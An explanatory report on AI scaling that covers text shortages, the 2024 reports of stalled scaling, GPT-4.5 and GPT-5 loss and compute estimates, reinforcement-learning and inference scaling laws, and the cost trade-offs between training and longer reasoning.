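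Kim and colleagues point to a theory to explain how the second model can improve on the first, even though the first could not have known anything absent from its training text. In this theory, the second model in effect combines what the first one learned with what it learns itself, much as an ensemble combines several models. Mixing in real text also avoided model collapse, the decline that other researchers have seen in models trained on the output of earlier models. The experiment supports using synthetic text to learn more from existing text, but it is not evidence that a model can generate an unlimited supply of new information.

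*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) studies another option, an extra training stage before a model sees natural text. It treats this stage as competing with stronger weight decay and ensembles for the same spare compute. The best choice may therefore change with the budget, and the gains from combining these methods may not add up.

Better selection of text can help even when the total amount stays the same, and the skills theory gives a reason. Suppose a model needs 1,000 examples to learn a certain kind of proof, and web text contains one example per billion tokens. The model would need a trillion tokens of web text, but only 100 billion if the developer selected text in which such proofs were ten times as common. For very rare skills, developers use models to generate examples or pay experts to write them. Strict filters leave less unique text, so developers have to repeat it sooner. Muennighoff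 and Rush instead tested ways to stretch the supply, by removing common filters or adding computer code.

### What a text limit changes for planners

The refitted Chinchilla formula shows how progress can slow while the law still holds. Suppose a developer has trained a model with 50 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. It can then obtain more compute, but perhaps no more text. Without repetition, the formula gives these losses:

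| Compute | Text grows with the model | Text stays at 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Starting budget | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 10 times | 1.94 | 1.95 |
| 100 times | 1.90 | 1.92 |
| 10,000 times | 1.85 | 1.91 |

Both columns come from the same equation. With fixed text, the loss cannot fall below 1.90, however large the model is. The difference between the columns is small at first, so a developer could run short of text for some time before noticing. Between 100 and 10,000 times the starting compute, a developer with fixed text gets about a third of the improvement of a developer without that limit.

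A commenter in the online discussion *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* argues that even a correct law has failed for practical purposes once nobody can use it to make better models. The commenter expects text to be "in a lot of trouble" with the compute available in 2028 to 2030.

Web text has been almost free compared with chips, so developers have spent far more on chips than on text. As unused text becomes scarce, private archives, licensed collections and expert-written examples become worth more money, especially in fields where the supply is already small. Research on learning more from each token also becomes more valuable. If the fivefold gain that Kim and colleagues estimated held for the largest models, and demand for text doubled every year, it would postpone a shortage by about 2.4 years.

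Chips would remain useful in a text shortage, because larger models, ensembles and synthetic text all use compute to make up for missing text. But a forecast that extends a curve of loss against compute depends on the supply of text growing too. Investors who rely on such a forecast should ask how many unique tokens it requires and where they will come from. If progress slows, a developer can test whether text is the cause by adding fresh text of the same kind to a smaller training run. If the loss returns to the original curve, the law still holds and the developer needs more text.

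## GPT-4.5 and the reports that scaling had stalled

In November 2024, several news outlets reported that new models at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were falling short of expectations. Insiders gave a shortage of good text as one explanation. Many observers then took GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 as confirmation that scaling had stopped working. The loss figures OpenAI published two years later suggest that the company had mostly stopped scaling up pretraining, and that loss did fall in the one large model it released during that time.

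### The reports of November 2024

The reports relied on unnamed employees. According to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, which summarized them, OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through training, but the finished model improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Google had seen slower gains than it expected from giving the next Gemini more text and compute. Anthropic had delayed Claude 3.5 Opus, the largest model in its family, because the model was not good enough for its size and cost. OpenAI staff also said that pretraining Orion on synthetic text had made it too similar to older models.

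None of these accounts included a loss figure, so they could not show whether any model's loss was higher than its scaling law predicted. The comparison with GPT-3 was also unfair to Orion, which OpenAI later released as GPT-4.5. *Notes and updates on GPT-5* puts the increase in pretraining compute at roughly a hundredfold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and tenfold from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. In the refitted Chinchilla formula, the reducible loss falls as about C^(−0.18), so a hundredfold increase in compute removes 56% of it, and a further tenfold increase removes 15% of the original amount. Even if the law held exactly, the second step would lower the loss only about a quarter as much as the first.

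Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded that "there is no wall". Anthropic's Dario Amodei saw no evidence of levelling off either, but said it could happen at any time. Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence, said the field was back in an "age of wonder and discovery".

In December 2024, at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Sutskever went further and said that pretraining as we know it would end. He argued that compute was still growing but text was not, because there is only one internet, and he compared data to a fossil fuel. He was predicting that an input would run out, and he did not dispute the fitted curve. The prediction got attention because Sutskever had been among the strongest believers in scale when OpenAI built GPT-3.

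### A large model with a poor reception

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 as a research preview on 27 February 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) calls it the company's "largest and best model for chat yet", but OpenAI said in its white paper that it was not a "frontier model". Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Its Largest AI Model Yet in Research Preview* (2025) reports that OpenAI used more compute and data than for any earlier release. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* says the fine-tuning after pretraining was similar to GPT-4o's, with some new techniques. GPT-4.5 was therefore a fairly direct test of the effect of more pretraining.

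GPT-4.5 was expensive to use. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model, lists prices of $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens.

Altman felt "a magic" in GPT-4.5 that he had not felt before, but its benchmark results did not impress people. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, by tmychow, recounts that the launch video showed small improvements over GPT-4o and worse results than o3-mini, a reasoning model that cost about a fiftieth as much. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and saw this as "a big disaster". On launch day, Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025) reported that pretraining had begun to bring diminishing returns. Six weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model.

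### Less compute for GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Until then, each whole-numbered GPT had used about 100 times the training compute of the one before, and the same increase would have put GPT-5 above 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has not published either figure. The estimate covers only the final training run, and Epoch AI thought GPT-5 had probably used more compute than GPT-4.5 in total, once experiments were included.

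Epoch AI's explanation was that OpenAI had found it cheaper to scale the training that comes after pretraining. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for all later training. Reasoning methods then made later training far more productive. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training could cut pretraining to $20 million, keep later training at $2 million, and get the same overall performance. The tenfold saving on pretraining is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies by benchmark.

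According to Epoch AI, OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself because it lacked time. Reasoning training requires many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and it requires training tasks that OpenAI had not yet collected. OpenAI was also under pressure to release a model soon, because competitors were ahead in coding and customers had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since 2023.

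### The case that scaling was ending

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had been making the broadest case against relying on scaling since 2022, when he published the essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". He argued that scaling laws are observed trends, like the long increase in the density of computer chips, and that such trends can end. He also thought they measured the wrong thing, because a model can get better at predicting words without understanding what the words describe. He therefore expected larger models to keep producing falsehoods and reasoning errors. After the 2024 reports, he argued that investors had valued AI companies as if scaling would lead to general intelligence. He warned that if all the laboratories reached the same plateau, their products would become interchangeable and price wars would keep them from recovering the cost of their chips.

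Sara Hooker, former head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, made a different argument in her 2025 essay "On the Slow Death of Scaling". She accepts that scale brought large gains but argues that the relationship between compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly. Small recent models often beat much larger, older ones. For example, Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, which was less than a year older and, by the 6ND rule, had taken about five times as much compute to train. Hooker also argues that large networks learn inefficiently, using much of their capacity on rare cases. She concludes that better data, better algorithms and more computation when a model is used would be better investments than scale, and that the belief in scale had drawn money and talent away from them.

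Hooker's argument works even if every scaling law is correct. She claims that better methods, which shift the whole scaling curve, now matter more than increasing scale. The Falcon example supports her view that better methods are valuable. It is weaker evidence against large training runs, because developers can use better methods in those too, as Meta did with its 405-billion-parameter model.

In an interview in November 2025, Sutskever divided the field's history into an age of research until about 2020, an age of scaling until 2025, and a new age of research with much bigger computers. He said scaling had appealed to companies because they knew more compute and data would bring results, which made it a low-risk way to spend money. He expected a further hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference but not to transform everything. In his view, the central problem was that models generalise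 much worse than people, and he did not think more of the same training would solve it.

A year later, a panel of 12 experts that included Hooker reached a similar conclusion in the report of AI100, a Stanford project that assesses the state of AI every five years. According to Constantin's (2026) summary, *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, the panel credited scaling with the main advances of the previous five years but thought that new, high-quality data was running short and that compute for leading models had become too expensive. The panel expected the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and giving models more time to reason. It also found that AI was "not yet paying its way", with no visible effect in macroeconomic data or company returns.

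### The case that it had paused

Those who thought the scaling law still held had to explain why nobody was doing bigger training runs. You's answer was that OpenAI did not have enough chips. He estimated that it had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. Leaked data suggested that GPT-4 had used 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. The newer H100 is about three times as good, so a run 100 times larger would have needed roughly 800,000 of them for months. Even a run of 10^27 FLOP, around 50 times GPT-4's compute, would have taken about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, and the company also needed chips to serve users and run experiments. Increasing compute a hundredfold every two years requires ten times as many chips each year, which You called unrealistic.

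Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, said pretraining was "just waiting for reasoning to catch up to log-linear returns", meaning that companies would return to pretraining once they had used up the easy gains from reasoning, the cheaper alternative. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's Mark Chen said GPT-4.5 itself showed that scaling had not reached its limits.

Another explanation is that OpenAI tried to scale up and did it badly. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous writer gw calls it basically common knowledge that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Such a failure would waste a developer's time and money without providing any evidence about the scaling law.

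Expectations were also a problem. By 2025 people were used to GPT-4o and the first reasoning models, which had improved on GPT-4 by means other than scaling up pretraining, and they compared GPT-4.5 with those models instead of with GPT-4. To isolate the effect of pretraining, tmychow used eight Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta had released them within eight months of each other, so their training methods should have been similar. tmychow used the relationship between their compute and benchmark scores to predict scores at GPT-4.5's estimated compute, and GPT-4.5 matched or beat those predictions.

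This was useful evidence in 2025, but OpenAI's post-training may have been better than Meta's, which could have raised GPT-4.5's scores and hidden a disappointing base model. One commenter on the post noted that this was very hard to know without access to the base models.

### What OpenAI's loss figures showed

The figures that Pachocki published in November 2026 supplied some of the missing evidence. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), there was little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. GPT-4.5 was the exception, with a clearly lower loss. (The much faster fall that began in early 2026 came after this episode.)

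If larger runs had stopped working, GPT-4.5's loss should have been close to that of the smaller models, and it was not. The models with similar losses also seem to have had similar amounts of training compute. Epoch AI estimated that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its compute. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, tripling compute removes only about 18% of the reducible loss. Some of the models on the flat part of the chart may also not be separate tests. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* argues that most OpenAI models are modifications of one another, and those that share a base model share its loss.

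The test text was probably not chosen to flatter GPT-4.5. In a 2025 discussion of the model, its developers had already called OpenAI's internal code their best held-out test and joked that a model "is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code).

Capability scores help explain why the lower loss disappointed people. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3, and GPT-4.5's score comes from the same Anthropic post:

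| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | close to GPT-4's | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | clearly lower | 137 |
| o3 | about the same as GPT-4o's | 149 |

More pretraining added about 10 points, but reinforcement learning added about 22 without reducing loss. GPT-4.5 was better than GPT-4o but a poor purchase for anyone who could use a reasoning model. The same scores count against Marcus's prediction of a plateau. Epoch AI found that the best capability scores had risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, although OpenAI's loss barely changed for most of that time. But much of the gain came from the kind of work Hooker had recommended.

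The evidence for a pause has limits. Without the training compute figure that Raschka asked for, nobody outside OpenAI can check whether GPT-4.5 matched its predicted scaling curve. It could have beaten GPT-4o and still fallen far short of the forecast. GPT-4.5 is also only one model from one company, so its results cannot show what went wrong with Gemini or Claude 3.5 Opus.

Measurement problems could account for part of the flat stretch. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the chart corrects for this. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If, hypothetically, the new tokenizer split the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model as good as GPT-4 would have a loss per token of 0.96 instead of 0.91. That would hide more than half of an improvement as large as the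 one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the chart's shape is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI concedes that the test set is small. The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 is safer evidence, because both models came after the tokenizer change.

A loss chart also can't show whether large training runs are worth their price. Sutskever and the AI100 panel were mainly worried about the supply of text, the cost of compute and what further scaling would achieve.

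### What the laboratories re-planned

Laboratories first changed how they divided their compute. All three companies in the 2024 reports shifted attention from pretraining to fine-tuning and to methods that use more computation per answer, and Anthropic also worked on agents. OpenAI focused on training smaller base models further. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's spending on research compute, including experiments and final runs, would still rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

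Experiments became more important because a failed large run had become so expensive. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said that a laboratory should be sure it has the algorithm right before committing to a large run. Grok 4 illustrates the risk of skipping this step. Its developer, xAI, pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, according to Transformer, but reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals.

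Companies postponed the largest runs but did not abandon them, and they kept building data centres. Epoch AI calculated that compute for the training that follows pretraining could not keep growing so fast for much more than a year, by which time it would roughly match the compute for pretraining. It therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. According to You, a pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP was unlikely before 2027. tmychow pointed out a commercial reason to return to larger base models: a model with more knowledge needs fewer reasoning tokens to reach an answer, which saves money every time someone uses it.

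OpenAI's return to pretraining produced GPT-5.5, code-named Spud, in April 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model as the result of two years of research, and at the launch Pachocki called the previous two years "surprisingly slow", as Natural 20 (2026) reported. GPT-5.5's loss was similar to GPT-4.5's, but OpenAI announced a price of $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, a fifteenth and a fifth of GPT-4.5's prices.

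## Reasoning models: scaling reinforcement learning and inference

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, two months before the reports that scaling had stalled. A reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps before it gives an answer. Developers can improve one without lowering its pretraining loss, either by giving it more reinforcement learning or by letting it write more before it answers. Benchmark scores rose quickly as a result, but part of the cost moved from the one-time training run to each answer the model generates.

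### How checkable tasks produce long reasoning

RL works best on tasks that a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a coding task with tests. One common method, GRPO, goes through these steps:

1. The model writes a group of attempts at the same problem, for example 16.
2. A program scores each attempt, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The algorithm compares each score with the group's average. It makes the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and the tokens in below-average attempts less likely.
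4. The developer repeats this with many thousands of problems.

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25. Each correct attempt is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. If all 16 fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. This kind of RL therefore needs problems that the model can already solve some of the time, so its starting point depends on pretraining.

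The model can learn to reason without being shown how. When it happens to check a step or start again after a mistake, its answer is more often correct, so the algorithm reinforces those habits. Attempts with these habits also tend to be longer, and the model's answers get longer as training goes on.

The Chinese company DeepSeek demonstrated this publicly in January 2025, when it released the parameters of its R1 model and described its training. For an experimental version, R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied RL directly to the base model of DeepSeek-V3 and rewarded only correct answers and following a required format. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad, rose from 15.6% to more than 70%, while its responses lengthened from hundreds of tokens to thousands. DeepSeek later put the cost of R1's additional training at about $294,000, compared with about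 $5.6 million for V3.

On Epoch AI's capability index (ECI), V3 scores 133.1 and R1, released less than a month later, scores 139.7. Pretraining cannot explain the difference because both models have the same base. But the finished R1 also had some fine-tuning on written examples, so RL may not account for all of it.

### The two curves for o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, the post that introduced o1, charts the model's accuracy on AIME against the compute used for RL and, separately, against the compute used to answer each question. Accuracy rises steadily in both charts, which put compute on a logarithmic axis without giving absolute amounts. OpenAI wrote that the constraints on this kind of scaling "differ substantially from those of LLM pretraining". It also reported that o1 ranked in the 89th percentile in competitive programming and answered a set of science questions more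 accurately than people with PhDs.

A straight line on a logarithmic axis means that each further gain of the same size takes a fixed multiple of compute, such as ten times as much. Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares the slopes of the two lines and calculates that RL compute typically has to grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference compute. On AIME, either increase raises accuracy from 20% to 80%, which is about 15 points for every tenfold increase in RL compute and about 30 points for every tenfold increase in inference compute.

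When OpenAI launched o3, o1's successor, it showed a longer training curve on another version of the exam. Ord reads it as a rise from about 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude of RL compute, three from o1's training and one from o3's. The slope is nearly the same as the earlier curve's.

In an earlier essay, Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord had warned that such charts make brute force look like steady progress. Results on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, illustrate this. Willison (2024) quotes the test's creator, François Chollet, as reporting that o3 scored 75.7% within a $10,000 compute limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. If cost rose in proportion, gaining those last 12 points or so made the run 172 times as expensive. But GPT-4o had scored only 5%, so most of o3's improvement over it came at the cheaper setting. OpenAI had trained o3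 on the test's public example puzzles, which probably helped.

### Trading model size for thinking time

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell et al., 2024) measured how far extra compute at inference could replace model size. The paper, from UC Berkeley and Google DeepMind, appeared a month before o1. It tested a model on competition mathematics problems, using the extra compute either to revise an answer several times or to generate many solutions while a second model scored the steps and guided the search. Easier problems benefited more from revision and harder ones from search. Choosing the method by difficulty matched the accuracy of generating many answers and picking the best, while using about a quarter of the compute.

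At equal total compute, a small model with extra inference beat a model 14 times its size on problems that the small model could sometimes solve. On the hardest problems, extra inference did little, and the compute was better used for pretraining. Expected use also affected the result, because a developer that expects to answer many questions has more reason to train a stronger model at the start. According to Agentic AI Wiki's *Inference-Time Scaling*, later work found that extra inference can also make it worthwhile to train a small model far past the Chinchilla ratio.

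MIRI's more recent *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a developer can reach the same performance with a tenth of the training compute by using about 25 times as much inference compute. In every period the paper covers, performance stopped improving beyond some number of tokens. Models with more training compute scored higher at any amount of inference compute, and larger models gained more from each token on harder, longer tasks.

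### RL curves with a ceiling

Developers had no equivalent of the Chinchilla law for RL until late 2025, when Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, published a study that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of problems a model solves. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey whose authors have since updated it, gives the formula as:

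r = r₀ + (A − r₀) / [1 + (C_mid / C)^B]

Here r is the pass rate after an amount C of RL compute, and r₀ is the pass rate before RL. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 80% and B is 1. A planner who has seen only the first two results below could also fit a power law to the error rate, with no ceiling below 100%.

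| RL compute, in multiples of C_mid | S-shaped curve | Power law through the first two points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 74.5% | 74.5% |
| 100 | 79.4% | 87.0% |
| 1,000 | 79.9% | 93.4% |

A further hundredfold increase would add 19 points under the power law but only about 5 under the S-shaped curve. The o1 charts can't show which shape is right, because the middle of an S-shaped curve looks almost straight on a logarithmic axis.

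The two kinds of law are more alike than they look. Rearranging the formula gives the distance to the ceiling:

A − r = (A − r₀) / [1 + (C / C_mid)^B]

When C is large, this distance shrinks as C^(−B), just as the reducible loss in pretraining shrinks as a power of compute. The main difference is the size of the exponent. If B is 1, ten times the compute removes about 90% of the remaining distance. In the refitted Chinchilla formula, where the exponent for compute is about 0.18, the same increase removes 34% of the reducible loss. A pass rate and a loss are different quantities, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. But RL can achieve most of its total gain within two or three orders of magnitude of compute, while pretraining gives smaller gains over a much wider range.

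Khatri and colleagues tested their formula by predicting the later part of long runs from the earlier part. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours and a larger one, which uses about 17 billion of its parameters on each token, for 50,000. The results followed the predicted curves closely, and scores on AIME showed a similar trend. But for the smaller model they extrapolated only from 50,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, a factor of two, whereas Meta's forecast for Llama 3 had covered a factor of 3,800.

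Many of the design choices tested changed how quickly a model approached its ceiling but had little effect on the ceiling itself. Model size had the largest effect on the ceiling, and the larger model overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the RL compute. Longer answers and larger batches also raised the ceiling but slowed early progress. The ceiling therefore depends on the recipe, the base model and the set of problems, and a developer that reaches it can raise it by going back to pretraining.

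Research in 2026 has turned to how best to allocate RL compute. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) studies how to divide the compute used for sampling attempts, which is roughly the question that Chinchilla answered for parameters and text. *To Critic or Not to Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared two RL methods in more than 1,200 training runs at Scale AI. PPO, the older method, trains a second network to predict how well an attempt will score. GRPO avoids this by using the group average. PPO generally did better with small batches and small compute budgets, but GRPO caught up as batches grew, and with large budgets it could match PPO using less compute. GRPO needed larger batches to catch up on longer and more complex tasks.

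A laboratory that chose its method from small experiments could therefore scale up the wrong one. OpenAI made a similar mistake in 2020, when errors that mainly affected small models distorted its advice on model size.

### How far ability moved

The best large-scale evidence comes from OpenAI's own models. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had pretraining losses between 0.902 and 0.904, according to 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, a Chinese commentary on Kaplan's post. The capability scores in that post come from AECI, Anthropic's internal index, but Epoch AI's figures are similar:

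| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's score | Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

OpenAI gained about 14 points between GPT-4o in May 2024 and o1 in December. In the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o it had gained fewer than 3. (Epoch AI's scores vary slightly between publications, partly because of updates to the index. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a new statistical method from November 2026.)

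The trend among the best models also became steeper. Epoch AI fits separate lines to record-setting models with and without reasoning. The line for models without reasoning rises by 6 points a year, and the line for reasoning models rises by 14. The reasoning line started almost 5 points above the other in September 2024 and was about 8 points above it by February 2025.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more carefully. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. On three of the measures (the ECI, a mathematics index and METR's time horizon), two separate lines worked best, with a jump when reasoning models began and progress two to three times faster afterwards. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes half the time.

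The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code for an unusual machine-learning problem, without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their RL at tasks like this. However, there was only about a year of earlier data, too little to detect a modest acceleration. The other three measures consist largely of mathematics and programming, where programs can check the answers, so progress may have sped up much less in work that is hard to check.

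The timing of the speedup also does not exactly match the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, which does not separate reasoning models from others, puts the change from about 8 points a year to about 15 in April 2024, five months before o1-preview. Progress on METR's measure sped up by 40% in October 2024. Developers also increased inference compute and improved their base models over this period, and Epoch AI counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so its steeper line includes gains from other sources.

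A breakdown by company makes the RL explanation more convincing. In a late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI. Progress in Anthropic's models did not accelerate until late 2025, also by a factor of about two. Many people attributed that second acceleration to AI agents helping with AI research, but nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic just began large-scale RL later.

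Epoch AI's scores are roughly consistent with this. Anthropic's best model improved by about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by about 22 a year up to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. But Anthropic had already released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so the explanation works only if the company waited several months before scaling up RL in earnest. If nostalgebraist is right, forecasters should expect a laboratory to speed up once and then continue at the faster rate, whereas further accelerations could follow if AI agents caused the second one.

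Researchers at METR have proposed that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and that this ability can improve while the base model's loss hardly changes. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that they offer this as a possible reason why capability scores did not rise faster as OpenAI's loss fell in 2026. They published it as a hypothesis in a research note, which METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

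### Ord's objection: most of the gain has to be bought again

Ord accepts that reasoning models are better but questions whether the gains can continue at an affordable cost. His argument begins with RL's small share of the original budget. The table below starts from the old 100-to-1 ratio of pretraining to later training and uses his figure of 15 points on AIME for each tenfold increase in RL.

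| Increase in RL compute | Increase in total training compute | Gain on AIME |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.1 times | 15 points |
| 100 times | 2 times | 30 points |
| 1,000 times | 11 times | 45 points |
| 10,000 times | 100 times | 60 points |

The first hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute only doubles total training compute. The next multiplies the total by 50 and improves the model no more than the first. OpenAI and its competitors made the early increases, which took relatively little compute, in 2024 and 2025, so Ord thinks their rapid progress in that period is weak evidence about future progress.

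Ord then asks how much of the improvement comes from better reasoning and how much from longer reasoning. *How Well Does RL Scale?* describes RL as training a model in more effective reasoning techniques, and inference scaling as giving it more room to use them. *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* compares performance at different answer lengths. It attributes to longer answers 63% of the gain on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 92% of the gain on a practice version of AIME.

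If most of the benefit appears only when a model writes more, users pay for it with every question. Ord adds that large AI companies were already beginning to use more compute to serve their models than to train them, so answers that cost 10 or 100 times as much would seriously affect their finances. He concludes that most future gains from RL will require companies to increase the number of reasoning tokens, and therefore the cost of using the models, by further orders of magnitude.

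### The replies

In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a Redwood Research post, Greenblatt (2026) objects that compute per task has risen for two reasons. Models may be using more compute on the same task, which is the trend that worries Ord. They are also doing larger tasks, which would take a person longer too. Suppose a model does a one-hour job for $5 that a person would do for $100, and a year later its successor does a 20-hour job for $100 that a person would do for $2,000. The cost per task has risen twentyfold but is still 5% of the cost of human labour. Greenblatt thinks most recent progress probably did not come from unsustainable inference spending.

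Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also points out that the evidence on RL scaling is thin, since the slopes come largely from a few charts of one company's models on one exam. It adds that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast. In Epoch AI's own scoring, GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in its family, reached 146.3 in March 2026, within a point of o3's score eleven months earlier. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which is small enough to run on a good personal computer, matched o1-mini after the same interval.

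Ord's percentages also depend on how one divides a joint effect. A model without RL gains much less from a longer answer because it has not learned to use the extra length, and a model with RL cannot use what it has learned if it is limited to a short answer. Both sides agree that RL helps mainly by making longer answers useful. Since the result depends on length and training together, assigning 92% of it to length and 8% to training is somewhat arbitrary.

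Ord is right that the newest abilities cost more per answer, and he is probably right that developers had already made the cheapest increases in RL. His conclusion that costs must keep rising by orders of magnitude is less certain because he does not account for how fast costs fall. Greenblatt's reply is also somewhat uncertain because it depends on models continuing to cost much less than people who could do the same work. Paying 5% of the human price for a twenty-hour job is a bargain, but using 172 times the compute to solve a few more puzzles may not be worth the expense.

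### Paid once or paid on every use

A developer pays for pretraining and RL once and spreads the cost over every answer the model gives, but pays for inference again with each answer. Whether more training or more inference is the cheaper way to improve a model therefore depends on how much people will use it.

In an invented example, a model costs $500 million to train and writes 500-token answers at $10 per million tokens. The developer can spend ten times as much on training or let the model write answers ten times as long. The table gives the full cost per answer in cents, assuming the extra training does not raise the cost per token.

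| Answers over the model's life | Original model | Ten times the training | Ten times the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 50.5 | 500.5 | 55.0 |
| 100 billion | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 1 trillion | 0.55 | 1.0 | 5.05 |

Longer reasoning is far cheaper than the larger training run if the model produces a billion answers, but costs five times as much if it produces a trillion. The two cost the same at 100 billion answers, where the original model's lifetime inference bill equals its training bill.

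MIRI's exchange rate favors training even more strongly. A developer that cuts its training compute to a tenth and makes up for it with 25 times the inference compute saves 0.9 of the original training compute but adds 24 times the original inference compute. Its total compute falls only if the original model would have used less than about 4% as much compute for inference as for training. Widely used models are far above that level.

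Longer reasoning therefore makes most sense for a few valuable questions, such as a research problem or a serious software fault, while training is the better way to improve abilities that everyone uses every day. A developer can also use long reasoning to find good answers and then train a new model on them, so that it pays for the reasoning once instead of with every use.

### Prices, chips and access

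Developers usually charge for reasoning tokens as output, even when users cannot read them. At GPT-5.5's price of $30 per million output tokens, a 500-token answer costs 1.5 cents. If the model first writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer costs 60 cents more. The price per token has therefore become a poor guide to a task's cost, and companies that sell unlimited use for a fixed monthly fee have reason to cap usage.

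Demand for chips also becomes more closely tied to use. A developer needs a very large cluster for a training run and can use it for other work afterwards. Reasoning models need chips for as long as people ask them questions, in proportion to the number of questions and the length of the answers. Each question can be answered separately, so a company can spread this work over many smaller data centres. Much of RL is similar, since the model spends a large part of training writing attempts. A shortage of text or a disappointing pretraining run would therefore not leave a company's chips idle. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the chips it makes with Google, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, though shipments alone do not show how much of the growth was for inference.

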